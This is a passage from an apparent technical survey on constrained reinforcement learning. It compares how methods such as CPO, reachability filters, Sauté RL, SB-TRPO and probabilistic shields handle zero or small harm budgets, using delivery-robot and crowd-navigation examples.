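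People in a real corridor make room for each other. If two neighbours each moved 10 centimetres aside, the robot would have the metre it needs. A robot can find this path only if it predicts how people will respond to its movements. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues modelled this kind of cooperation and tested navigation in 488 runs through real crowds. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), concludes that such a model is critical for safe and efficient navigation in dense crowds.

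Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) designed *Frozone* to reduce freezing without relying on pedestrians to cooperate. The robot predicts where pedestrians are about to close in and steers away before it gets trapped. This cut freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods in difficult scenarios. The method is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and they acknowledge that freezing is hard to avoid completely in denser crowds unless people cooperate.

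Even a robot with a good model of cooperation would have the same problem under a zero budget. Its model might predict that the two neighbours will move aside 999 times in 1,000. A robot that weighs risks could use that prediction, but a zero budget rules out the path because there is still some chance of hitting one of them. The robot can use the gap only if the model predicts that people will always make room, or that the robot can always stop in time.

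Stopping isn't necessarily harmless either. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues warn that a robot that halts or oscillates in a crowd may end up in a collision. Waiting in CROSSING carries the same risk. The cost function may also omit the harm caused by not acting. If a robot is carrying urgent medicine and the designer records only collisions, failing to deliver the medicine to a patient adds nothing to J_c.

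### What simulated hazards can show about people

The benchmark results are a poor measure of how often any of these robots would hurt someone. Many of the hazards are only marked zones, and on the Push tasks Yang and colleagues count the time steps the robot spends in violation. A robot that lingers in a marked circle therefore gets a much higher cost than one that crosses it quickly, but if the hazard were a pedestrian, the faster robot might do more damage.

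The hazards in the Goal and Push tasks also don't react to the robot. Unlike people in a crowd, they don't step aside to let it pass or walk into its path without noticing it. A robot that learns to avoid them learns nothing about cooperation, which the crowd studies found to be essential.

The number of test episodes also matters. Wagner and colleagues average each run over its last 50 episodes, and Yang and colleagues test each trained policy for 50 episodes. By the 3/n rule for harmless trials, 50 episodes without a violation can rule out only risks above about 6% per episode. A delivery robot with a 6% chance of a collision on every trip would be dangerous.

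Failures in simulation are more informative than successes. An algorithm that can't reliably keep a robot out of a stationary circle after 20 million practice steps gives us no reason to trust its policy near people. Simulations are also a fair test of whether one algorithm misses safe policies that another can find, because all the algorithms face the same hazards. CPO's car was needlessly idle on Car Circle, and that would still be true if the boundary had been a row of pedestrians.

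## Methods that keep zero as the target

CPO's car stood nearly idle on Car Circle even though a useful policy with almost no violations existed. Several newer methods therefore keep the harm budget at zero and change how the agent tries to meet it. They differ most in what the agent does when no policy can meet that budget.

### Reachability without chance

Engineers use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to work out, for each state, how bad the worst future violation will be if the system acts as carefully as possible. The designer supplies a harm function h(s), which is positive in unsafe states, larger for worse violations, and zero or negative in safe states. If the dynamics are deterministic, each policy leads to a single future from a given state, and its peak harm is the largest value of h along the way. The lowest peak harm that any policy can achieve is

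V_h(s) = min over π of max over t of h(s_t).

The feasible set contains exactly the states where V_h(s) ≤ 0. Inside it, the agent maximises reward while keeping peak harm at or below zero. Outside it, the agent ignores reward and minimises peak harm.

Suppose a cart has to stay between −1 and 1 on a track and can brake at 1 unit per second squared. At position 0.8, moving outwards at a speed of 0.6, it needs 0.18 units to stop, so it is still in the feasible set. At a speed of 0.9, it needs 0.405 units and can't stop before 1.205. The cart is still within its limits, but its lowest possible peak harm is already 0.205.

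To use this for control, the agent needs a value for each action:

Q_h(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′)}

where s′ is the state that follows. The worst harm is either happening now or still to come under the best continuation.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use Q_h to build a filter between the policy and the robot. The policy proposes an action, and the filter, a neural network, replaces it with a nearby action that it predicts to be safe. Training adjusts the filter to minimise

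(distance from the proposed action)² + λ max(0, Q_h(s, a) + δ)

where δ is a small safety margin and λ rises during training to a fixed maximum. The policy itself trains on reward alone, but with the filter in place, so it learns to propose actions that still work after filtering.

If no action is safe, the second term is positive for every action, and a large λ pushes the filter towards the least harmful one. If the minimisation is exact, the chosen action's predicted peak harm exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between any two actions.

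A perfect filter never lets the system leave the feasible set and never changes an action that would have kept it there. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for feasible states, the best policy trained through such a filter gets as much reward as the best safe policy. The learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the robot has no formal guarantee.

They tested the method on the cart, with a reward that pulled it towards 2 or −2, outside the permitted stretch. From feasible starts, the cart never left the stretch. From infeasible starts, it braked immediately, and its average peak harm matched the lowest of any method. With half the chosen maximum λ, the cart still stayed safe in 99.99% of episodes, but with a quarter of it, the cart stayed safe in only about 0.01%. As with a cap on the Lagrange multiplier, the designer has to find a maximum that is high enough.

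A simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints had to walk near an area representing a person. It stayed out of the area in 99.95% of 4,096 episodes, which leaves about two violations, and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. In a harder test, a push at the start of each episode could make a violation difficult or impossible to avoid. The robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person. It stayed out of the area in 85.45% of these episodes, slightly more than the best competing method's 84.52%, but earned less reward. The tests did not measure how hard an impact would be or whether it would injure anyone.

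Another weakness of minimising peak harm is that it ignores any harm below the peak. Suppose a robot can't avoid a collision of severity 5. Afterwards it could stop, or carry on and cause ten more collisions of severity 4. Both futures have a peak harm of 5, so the method rates them equally, although the total harm is 5 in one and 45 in the other. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to RCRL, an earlier deterministic method, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They add that an agent minimising peak harm may never return to the feasible set, even when it could.

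### Reachability with chance

The deterministic assumption matters in CROSSING because every action can end in a collision. If peak harm means the worst possible outcome, it is 1 for Wait, Slow and Fast, and the robot has no reason to wait. If it means an average over outcomes, the result depends on the numbers assigned to safety and harm.

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, train an agent entirely from recorded data, so that it causes no harm while learning. They set h to −1 for a harmless state and 25 for a violation, and train a network to estimate the worst future value of h. Training raises reward where the estimates for the state and the recorded action are both at or below zero, lowers the estimated violation where both are above zero, and skips the mixed cases. The method needs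 no multiplier to balance reward against harm. When the agent is in use, it samples actions less widely as it gets closer to a predicted violation. The method met the cost limit on every benchmark task they tried.

The definition behind the network takes a maximum along one trajectory, but the network learns by minimising squared error, which averages over the different states that may come next. In CROSSING, ignoring discounting, the estimate for waiting would be

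0.9998 × (−1) + 0.0002 × 25 = −0.9948

and the estimate for going Fast would be −0.74. Both are below zero, so training would count both as feasible and favour Fast for its higher reward. With these settings, a one-off risk counts as infeasible only if it is above 1 in 26, or about 3.8%. A method designed to keep violations at zero would have acquired a risk threshold that nobody chose.

Another method measures risk in a way that depends on when harm happens. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, prove that their measure is zero exactly on the states from which the current policy stays safe forever, if both the dynamics and the policy are deterministic. When an update that raises reward would also raise risk, their algorithm removes the parts of the reward-raising and risk-lowering directions that oppose each other. With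 exact gradients and small enough steps, the policy gets close to the lowest risk after a bounded number of updates. In an emergency-braking test, the policy stayed feasible from every state they evaluated and came within about 1% of the optimum on average.

If violations are binary, the measure becomes the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps before the first violation. An agent that can't avoid harm can therefore lower it by delaying the harm.

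RESPO, the method of Ganai and colleagues, deals with chance directly. It replaces membership of the feasible set with φ(s), the probability that a violation ever happens from state s. This probability is 1 if s is already unsafe, and otherwise the average of φ over the states that may come next. Let φ* be its value under a policy that minimises expected harm. RESPO then maximises

(1 − φ*)J_r − φ*J_c

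subject to J_c = 0 "with probability 1 − φ*". If φ* is 0, this is the ordinary problem with a zero budget. If φ* is 1, only harm counts.

Ganai and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, their algorithm almost surely converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof assumes that a harmless policy exists from every starting state where φ* is zero. It doesn't require slack in the constraint, so the assumption holds in DOCK, where Slater's condition fails. They also prove that an agent outside the feasible set will return to it whenever some policy can, with the least total harm on the way. That result assumes deterministic dynamics and a discount factor close enough to 1.

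In CROSSING, φ* is 0.0002, so reward keeps 99.98% of its weight and only the constraint can stop the robot from going Fast. The constraint is hard to interpret here, because J_c is a fixed number for each policy and can't be zero 99.98% of the time. The algorithm enforces it with a multiplier λ that rises in proportion to (1 − φ)J_c, so while the robot waits, λ rises 99.98% as fast as under ordinary dual ascent. λ stops rising only because the algorithm confines it to a bounded range, which again amounts to a cap. RESPO removes the runaway multiplier where harm is almost certain, but not where a small risk is unavoidable.

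RESPO did better than the usual methods in simulation. PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward, while RESPO earned considerably more and kept violations low. On Point Button, RCRL earned slightly more than RESPO but incurred more than three times the cost. If RESPO's network for φ learned too slowly, λ could become very large before the estimate was ready, and the agent became overcautious. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also identifies estimating φ* as the main difficulty with the method.

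### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the harm budget to every single run instead of to the average. They add a number z to the state, which records how much of the budget is left. It starts at d and changes by the rule

z′ = (z − c)/γ

where c is the cost of the current step. (The division by γ accounts for discounting. With γ at 1, the rule just subtracts each cost.) The agent earns its usual reward while z is at least zero. Once z is negative, it receives a penalty of n at every step instead.

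The agent can now observe how much budget remains and act more cautiously as it runs out. The new problem has no constraint, so almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. Sootla and colleagues prove that, if n is infinite, any optimal policy with a finite value stays within the budget almost surely and earns the most reward of all policies that do. They also show that the optimal value approaches its value at infinite n as n grows, which matters because an algorithm needs a finite n.

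A budget for each run, unlike a budget for the average, can't express a limit such as "at most one collision in 2,000 trips". One collision in CROSSING counts as 1 against the budget, so any budget below 1 forbids collisions, just as zero does. A budget of 1 permits a collision on every trip, so the robot would go Fast.

When the initial budget is zero, the remaining budget z stays at zero until the first harm and is negative for the rest of the run, so it acts as a flag for whether any harm has happened yet. With an infinite penalty, the method is equivalent to the barrier function. With a finite penalty of n per step, the first harm brings a fixed total discounted penalty of roughly n/(1 − γ) in an endless run, or 20,000 if n is 200 and γ is 0.99.

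Once the first harm sets the flag, the agent receives the same penalty whatever it does, so it has no reason to avoid a second collision. In a simulator, a designer could easily end the run after the first harm, but a robot on a street would still be moving.

If a zero budget is infeasible, an infinite penalty makes every policy infinitely bad, so waiting in CROSSING scores no better than going Fast. A finite penalty can give waiting the better score, but it acts like a cap on λ, so the robot waits only if the penalties after a collision add up to more than 10,000.

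The published code would also need a small change to accept a budget of zero, because it divides each cost by the starting budget. Sootla and colleagues ran their experiments with budgets of 5 or more. On a task where a robot has to swing a pendulum upright, every test run of their method stayed within a budget of 30, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it on some runs. On a double pendulum, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average, with low costs from some starting positions and high costs from others. Sootla and colleagues tested each policy on 100 runs, so a policy with no violations could still have a risk of up to about 3% per run. On the more complicated Safety Gym tasks, a few runs of their method exceeded the budget.

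Raising n didn't always help. On the double pendulum, an n of 100 led to fewer bad runs than an n of 0, but 10,000 and 100,000 led to more. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the task's ordinary costs were between 0 and 1. They also accept that requiring safety with probability one can be too restrictive for some applications.

### SB-TRPO

Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO to avoid the trap that leaves CPO's robot in its depot. The designer supplies a reward, a cost and a fraction β. At update k, let c_k be the expected harm of the current policy and c_k* the lowest expected harm of any policy in the trust region. The new policy is the one in the trust region with the highest reward that satisfies

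J_c(π) ≤ c_k − β(c_k − c_k*).

For example, if harm is 0.025 and could fall to 0.021 in one update, a β of 0.75 requires it to fall to 0.022. The least harmful policy in the trust region always meets this requirement, so the algorithm doesn't need a recovery phase. With β at 1, the update is the same as CPO's, except that it uses reward to break ties during recovery.

In the depot example, the robot goes out with probability p and, once outside, crosses the risky car park with probability q, both initially 0.5. If a small CPO update lowers p to 0.49 and q to 0.48, SB-TRPO with the same trust region and a β of 0.75 would raise p to about 0.502 and lower q to about 0.476. SB-TRPO achieves three quarters of CPO's reduction in harm entirely by making the robot less likely to cross the car park, and uses the rest of the trust region to make the robot go out slightly more often.

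At this starting point, lowering q alone can achieve 82% of the largest available reduction in harm, so any β below 0.82 lets p rise immediately. With a β of 0.9, p would fall at first. But as q shrinks, going outside becomes less dangerous, and lowering q accounts for more of the available reduction. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, lowering q alone can achieve 97% of it. Any β below 1 therefore eventually lets p rise, and only a β of 1 always prevents this.

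Wagner and colleagues prove a general version of this as their Theorem 1. In a finite CMDP, from any starting policy:

- if 0 < β ≤ 1, expected harm converges to d_min;
- if 0 < β < 1, expected reward also converges to the highest reward of any policy whose expected harm is d_min.

The proof for harm uses the fact that harm never rises from one update to the next. If harm settled above d_min, mixing a small share of a safer policy into the current one would reduce it. A small enough share keeps the mixture inside the trust region, so the update would have to reduce harm further. The proof for reward mixes in a policy that has the most reward among the least harmful ones. This step requires β to be below 1, because the mixture must keep some of the current policy for the KL divergence to stay finite.

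The theorem also covers infeasible budgets. In CROSSING, harm converges to 0.0002 and the robot ends up waiting, with no multiplier to grow without bound. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the robot in DOCK would still have a small chance of driving after any finite number of updates, for the same reason that CPO can't rule out the car park in one update.

The theorem also assumes that each update finds the best policy exactly. The practical algorithm calculates one step that raises reward and one that lowers harm, then combines them with just enough weight on harm to get the required reduction. If the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough, the combined step lowers harm. It also avoids lowering reward if the harm-reducing step doesn't conflict with reward. Neither result is certain when the gradients are noisy.

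### Minimising harm first

The limit in Theorem 1 also solves a simpler problem, in which a designer first minimises harm and then maximises reward among the policies with the least harm. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, after dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use later letters only to break ties.

With a small, known model, the calculation has two stages:

1. Ignore the reward and calculate d_min and the lowest expected harm from every state. In each state, keep only the actions that achieve that lowest value.
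2. Ignore the harm and find the policy with the highest reward that uses only the remaining actions.

This method needs no budget or multiplier. It returns the best harmless policy if a zero budget is feasible, and otherwise the best policy whose expected harm is d_min, so the calculation always has an answer.

Augmented Lagrangian methods can find the same policy without calculating d_min first. They add a penalty on the square of the violation to the usual Lagrangian. For a zero budget, each round chooses the policy that minimises

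−J_r + λJ_c + (w/2)J_c²

and then adds wJ_c to λ, where w is a positive weight. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, explain what earlier researchers proved about such methods when the constraints of a convex problem are infeasible. The solutions converge to those of the closest feasible problem, in which the constraints have shifted by the smallest amount that makes them possible to meet. In CROSSING, this would change the budget from 0 to 0.0002. (A finite CMDP is convex if one optimises over how often the agent takes each action in each state. Training a neural network usually isn't.)

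The multiplier λ still grows without bound in this version, rising by 0.0002w in every round while the robot waits in CROSSING. The theory guarantees that the policy still settles, as long as the algorithm solves each round accurately enough.

Andrews and colleagues extend the method to constraints of unequal importance. They give the less important constraint a weight that shrinks relative to that of the more important one. If the more important constraint is feasible by itself, the solution meets it exactly, then violates the other one as little as possible, and only then optimises the original objective.

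They illustrated this with a simulated car that learns from an expert driver. A pedestrian sometimes steps onto a crossing at short notice, and the car can't brake in time without exceeding a limit on acceleration. The expert hit the pedestrian in 18% of runs. A car trained with only the acceleration limit hit the pedestrian in 31% of runs, and a car trained with equal weight on the acceleration and pedestrian constraints did so in 14%. Giving priority to the pedestrian constraint reduced this to 0%.

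That result depends on the important constraint being feasible. The simulated car could brake as hard as it needed to by exceeding the acceleration limit, which made the ride less comfortable. If the limit had come from the grip of the tyres, no ordering of the constraints would have stopped the car in time.

### What the robot does

The two-stage calculation gives these results for the delivery robot, with and without a fenced lane that earns 5 per trip:

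| Situation | Least achievable harm | Actions left after stage one | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOCK | 0 | Wait | Wait | 0 |
| CROSSING | 0.0002 | Wait | Wait | 0 |
| DOCK with a harmless lane | 0 | Wait, Lane | Lane | 5 |
| CROSSING with a lane whose risk is 0.00021 | 0.0002 | Wait | Wait | 0 |

Minimising harm first avoids the runaway multiplier because it doesn't use one, but in DOCK and CROSSING the robot still waits on every trip and makes no deliveries. When there is a harmless lane, the method finds the useful policy that a badly trained agent would miss.

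In the last row, the robot gives up every delivery to avoid one extra collision in 100,000 trips. It would do the same for a difference a thousand times smaller. A learning agent would also struggle to apply the rule, because telling a risk of 0.0002 from one of 0.00021 takes about 16 million trips with each action. With less data, chance would often decide which action passes the first stage.

Designers usually handle such near-ties with a tolerance. If they accept any policy whose harm is within 0.00001 of the minimum, the robot in the last row can use the lane. The tolerance also gives dual ascent the slack that Slater's condition requires. But it also permits occasional risky actions, so a robot in CROSSING without a lane could go Slow on 1.25% of its trips. In DOCK, where the minimum is zero, a tolerance of 0.00001 is the same as a harm budget of 0.00001.

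## Small positive budgets and what they permit

A harm budget slightly above zero lets the robot in DOCK make some deliveries. With a budget of 0.0005, or one collision in 2,000 trips, its best policy is to go Slow on a random half of its trips and wait on the rest, which earns an average of 4 per trip. These are the best policies for a range of budgets:

| Budget | Best policy in DOCK | Reward in DOCK | Best policy in CROSSING | Reward in CROSSING |
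|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wait | 0 | None is feasible | – |
| 0.0002 | Slow on 20% of trips | 1.6 | Wait | 0 |
| 0.0005 | Slow on 50% of trips | 4 | Slow on 37.5% of trips | 3 |
| 0.001 | Slow | 8 | Slow | 8 |
| 0.004 | Slow, but Fast on a third of trips | 8.67 | Slow, but Fast on a third of trips | 8.67 |
| 0.01 | Fast | 10 | Fast | 10 |

In DOCK, each extra 0.0001 of budget adds 0.8 to the reward until the budget reaches 0.001. Beyond that, each extra 0.0001 adds only about 0.02. A designer who knew these numbers would probably stop at 0.001, where the robot gets 80% of its highest possible reward with 10% of the harm.

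In CROSSING, waiting uses up the smallest feasible budget, d_min = 0.0002, so the robot moves only if its budget is above d_min.

The budget limits the average risk, which can differ from the risk on a particular trip. With a budget of 0.0005 in DOCK, the robot in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to go. When it sets off, people on the street face a risk of 0.001, twice the budget.

### Why optimal policies spend the whole budget

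Suppose a policy causes less harm than the budget allows, and a more harmful policy earns more reward. Using the more harmful policy on a small enough share of trips would raise the reward and stay within the budget, so the original policy isn't optimal. An optimal policy therefore leaves part of the budget unused only if no policy, even one that exceeds the budget, could earn more. In DOCK, that happens only when the budget is above 0.01 and the robot goes Fast on every trip.

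This causes trouble when a designer intends part of the budget as a margin for accidents. Suppose she finds that slow driving causes 0.001 collisions per trip and sets the budget at 0.002 to leave a margin. The best policy is then to go Fast on one trip in nine, which doubles collisions and raises reward by less than 3%.

Safety improvements can disappear in the same way. Suppose better brakes halve the risk of both Slow and Fast, and the budget stays at 0.001. The robot, which used to go Slow on every trip, can now go Fast on one trip in nine within the budget. It earns 8.22 instead of 8 and hits as many people as before.

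One remedy is to lower the budget whenever the robot gets safer. Another is to combine the budget with a fixed penalty for harm. With a penalty of 1,000 per collision, going Slow is worth 7 and going Fast is worth 0, so the robot with the old brakes would go Slow on every trip and use only half of a 0.002 budget. But the designer then has to choose a penalty, and the budget was supposed to avoid that choice.

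Trained robots don't follow the optimal policy exactly, but they can use a looser limit in a similar way. Robots trained with CPO did this when Wagner and colleagues raised the limit to 15.

### Other kinds of tolerance

A designer who is willing to accept some harm doesn't have to limit the expected total. She could instead cap the harm in each run, limit the probability of any harm, or compare each action with the safest one available. These rules can lead to very different behaviour:

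| Rule | Best policy in DOCK | Best policy in CROSSING |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.0005 expected collisions per trip | Slow on 50% of trips | Slow on 37.5% of trips |
| At most a 0.0005 probability of any collision on a trip | Slow on 50% of trips | Slow on 37.5% of trips |
| Never more than 0 collisions on a trip | Wait | None is feasible |
| Never more than 1 collision on a trip | Fast | Fast |
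| No action more than 10 times as risky as the safest | Wait | Slow |

The limits on expected collisions and on probability agree here only because a trip can include at most one collision.

### Capping the harm in each run

A cap applies to every run separately. If C is the total cost of a run, Wachi and colleagues write the constraint as

P(C ≤ d) = 1.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that requiring a policy never to exceed the budget d is stricter than the usual constraint, which only limits the average. A policy can stay within d on average and still sometimes exceed it.

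Castellano and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that repeatedly chooses between left and right. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. If the limit on expected damage is c, the best policy that ignores the past goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time.

With c at 5, that probability is 5/6. The average damage is 5 units, but about 17% of episodes have none, 33% have more than 5 and 2.6% have 20 or more. With a cap of 5 on each episode, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, so the damage is always 5.

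The comparison slightly exaggerates the fault in the limit on expected damage, which permits the erratic policy but doesn't require it. An agent that counts to five also has an expected damage of 5 and earns the same average reward, so it is equally good under that limit.

In a variation, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. The policy limited to 5 units of expected damage goes left with probability 5/5.6, or about 0.89. The capped agent keeps going left until it has done 5 units of damage. Both agents earn about 8.3 on average, but the capped agent always earns at least 5 and never does more than 5 units of damage.

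An agent needs a memory to follow a cap like this. Without one, it has to go left with the same probability every time, and if that probability is above zero, it may go left six times in a row. The only safe policy without a memory always goes right and earns nothing. Castellano and colleagues therefore include the remaining allowance in the state, as Sauté RL does. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot with two acceptable routes through a hazard. The routes cross, and a robot that switches from one to the other may spend too long in the hazard, so at the crossing it needs a record of which route it took to get there.

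As with Sauté RL, a cap can't limit how often a rare injury happens. The capped agent in the two-action example also uses up its whole allowance in every episode.

### Limiting the probability of any harm

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms work with totals over time, so researchers often replace a limit on the probability of harm with a limit on a total. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses the probability of being in a safe state, averaged over the steps in a run. A policy with a 99% chance of staying safe throughout must average at least 99%, but the reverse isn't true. If a robot faces an independent 1% risk at each of 1,000 steps, its average is 99%, but its chance of a harmless run is about 1 in 23,000.

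To guarantee safety over the whole run, the designer can divide the acceptable probability by the number of steps, as the constraint in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* does. To keep the probability of harm over 1,000 steps below 1%, it allows an average risk of 1 in 100,000 per step, or 0.01 expected unsafe steps per run. (With discounting, the probability can slightly exceed the limit unless the designer tightens the allowance.)

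Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps per run to 0.01 is enough to keep the probability of harm at or below 1%, but it is stricter than necessary. Suppose a robot causes no harm in 999 of every 1,000 runs and spends 100 steps in an unsafe state in the other. Its probability of harm is 0.001, well below 1%, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, ten times the limit.

Some guarantees give the probability that policies stay within the budget, not how often harm happens. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm tries will stay within a limit on expected cost. If that probability is 99%, there is up to a 1% chance that the algorithm will try a policy that breaks the limit. In the other 99% of cases, the robot can still hurt people at the rate the budget allows, and a single run can exceed the budget because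 the limit applies to the average.

### Shields with a relative threshold

A shield is a component that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that are too dangerous. For every available action, the shield designed by Jansen and colleagues looks up the probability of reaching an unsafe state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It allows an action if

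strictness × risk of the action ≤ risk of the safest action,

where the designer chooses a strictness between 0 and 1. At 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. At 0.1, it allows actions up to ten times as risky as the safest, and at 0 it blocks nothing.

The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a permitted action. A fixed threshold doesn't guarantee this. For example, blocking every action with a risk above 0.0001 would leave the robot in CROSSING with no permitted action, not even waiting.

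But when a harmless action is available, the relative threshold blocks every risky action at any strictness above 0. Waiting in DOCK has zero risk, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the shield blocks Slow. In CROSSING, it allows Slow at a strictness of 0.1, although driving is exactly as dangerous there as in DOCK. Jansen and colleagues suggest weakening the shield temporarily when the agent stops making progress. In DOCK, this would have no effect until the strictness reached 0, when the shield would allow Fast as well as Slow.

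A shield can also let small risks accumulate if it calculates each action's risk as though only the safest actions will follow. Suppose a robot chooses at each of ten steps between an action with a risk of 0.0001 and one with a risk of 0.001. Always taking the safer action gives a total risk of about 0.001. Taking the riskier action once and then the safer one nine times gives about 0.0019, so a shield with a strictness of 0.5 allows it. But if the shield repeats this comparison at every step, each time over the next ten steps, the robot can take the riskier action all ten times. Its total risk is then about 0.01, which is ten times the minimum instead of twice. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation likely.

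In tests on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while avoiding ghosts, the shield looked ten steps ahead. Over 300 training episodes on a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts, the figures were 7% and 1%. On the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent never won, although the shield raised its average score. Looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to stop the ghosts from surrounding the agent.

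In a simulated warehouse, a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with other vehicles. Shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%, and shielding more crossings had very little further effect.

### Shields with a limit on total risk

To stop risks from accumulating, a shield can keep track of how much risk the agent has left. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with a limit p on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The agent carries its remaining allowance as part of the state. At each step, it chooses an action and decides how much allowance it will have in each state that might follow, subject to two conditions:

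- The average allowance in the next states, weighted by their probabilities, can't exceed the current allowance.
- The allowance in each state must be at least the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from there.

Suppose a robot has an allowance of 0.01 and is equally likely to arrive in a quiet street or a busy one. It could plan for 0.002 in the quiet street and 0.018 in the busy one, which average 0.01. This is useful if taking risks earns more reward in the busy street. With an allowance of 0.002 in the ten-step example, the robot could take the riskier action once and would have to act safely in the other nine steps.

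Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that follows these rules keeps the total risk within p, even during training. The guarantee requires knowing the safety dynamics, the part of the transition probabilities that affects whether the agent reaches an unsafe state. It also requires an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from each state. The usual algorithm approaches that risk from below and might stop too early, so they use one that gives an upper bound.

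This makes some slack useful in practice. If p is exactly 0.0002 in CROSSING and the calculated bound is 0.000201, the algorithm can't build the shield, even though waiting would meet the limit. The safety proof doesn't use Slater's condition, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume it to prove that the reward approaches the optimum as the bound gets tighter.

Tests of the shield used limits of 0.001 on a media-streaming task, 0.01 on Pac-Man and two tasks about crossing a bridge over lava, and 0.05 on two grids containing bombs. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment, and it earned almost the highest possible reward on the bridge and bomb tasks. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward on every task.

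The shield had an important advantage because it started with a model of the hazards, while the other algorithms had to learn about them by encountering them. The limits also mean different things on different tasks. In media streaming, a state is unsafe if the agent has used the faster download rate more than 20 times in 40 steps. A 0.001 chance of that is a minor inconvenience, but a 0.05 chance of hitting a bomb means that the agent hits one in about every 20 episodes.

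### ProSh

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a shield that needs no model of the environment. A neural network called a critic estimates the lowest expected future cost of each action. The agent carries a cost allowance, and the shield adjusts the probabilities of its actions instead of blocking individual actions. If the proposed policy's expected cost exceeds the allowance, the shield mixes in just enough of the safest action to bring it within the allowance.

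If the robot in DOCK has a budget of 0.0005 and proposes to go Slow, the shield makes it wait half the time. This is the best policy for that budget, and a shield that blocked every action above the budget couldn't produce it. If the robot proposes to go Fast, the shield makes it wait 95% of the time, and the reward is only 0.5. The shield keeps the robot within its budget, but the robot still has to learn which action earns the most reward within it.

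The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If its largest error is Δ, the expected cost can exceed the starting allowance by up to

2Δ/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99, the possible excess is 200 times the critic's error. To keep it below 0.001, the critic has to be accurate to within 0.000005 everywhere. That is hard for a neural network estimating rare collisions, and it gets harder as the budget gets smaller.

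Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that ProSh can approach the best reward only when the environment is deterministic. When an action can lead to several states, ProSh gives each state a budget equal to its estimated minimum cost plus the same surplus. A robot that might arrive in a quiet street or a busy one can't save its surplus for the street where it would earn more reward. The limit on expected cost still applies, but the robot may earn less than it could. The researchers suggest that a future version could learn where risk is most worthwhile.

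ProSh was tested on six *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks. With a cost limit of 10, it stayed within the limit throughout training on the two speed-limit tasks, and after a short initial period on the two circle tasks. On the two goal tasks, with a limit of 5, its average cost was below the limit, but the spread across runs extended above it. Sauté RL was safer on the goal tasks but earned almost no reward. These limits allow several units of cost per episode, so the results are weak evidence of how ProSh would perform with a budget of 0.001.

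### Changing the budget during training

Sootla and colleagues' method, Simmer, starts training with a strict budget and gradually raises it to the intended one. They had noticed that agents with lower budgets usually caused a smaller burst of harm early in training. On Safety Gym, they raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5.

The schedule can also respond to the agent's behaviour. One version uses a controller similar to the PID controller for λ, and another uses Q-learning to decide when to change the budget. Both raise the budget when harm is well below it and lower it when harm is too high.

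On a pendulum swing-up task, both versions reduced the number of training runs that broke the constraint. The controller did better, but it relied on more input from the designer, who had already chosen when the budget should rise. On Safety Gym, adding a schedule to PID-Lagrangian left the reward about the same and generally reduced harm during training, but the agent needs more training data because it has to learn a series of policies.

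Simmer doesn't prevent the initial burst of violations, and Sootla and colleagues see no way to do so without further assumptions about the environment. It also doesn't provably guarantee safety. It can't help a designer whose final budget is zero, because there is no stricter feasible budget to start from. A designer could start at zero and finish with a small positive budget, but Sootla and colleagues assume that the agent can solve the task at every budget in the schedule, and in DOCK the robot would begin by learning to wait.

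### From one trip to a fleet

A company that runs delivery robots for years will care about the long-run average harm per trip, which a discounted budget may not control. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, note that a limit on discounted cost need not impose a similar limit on the long-run average. With γ at 0.99, a robot that did no harm for 1,000 steps and then caused a collision at every step would have a discounted cost of only about 0.004.

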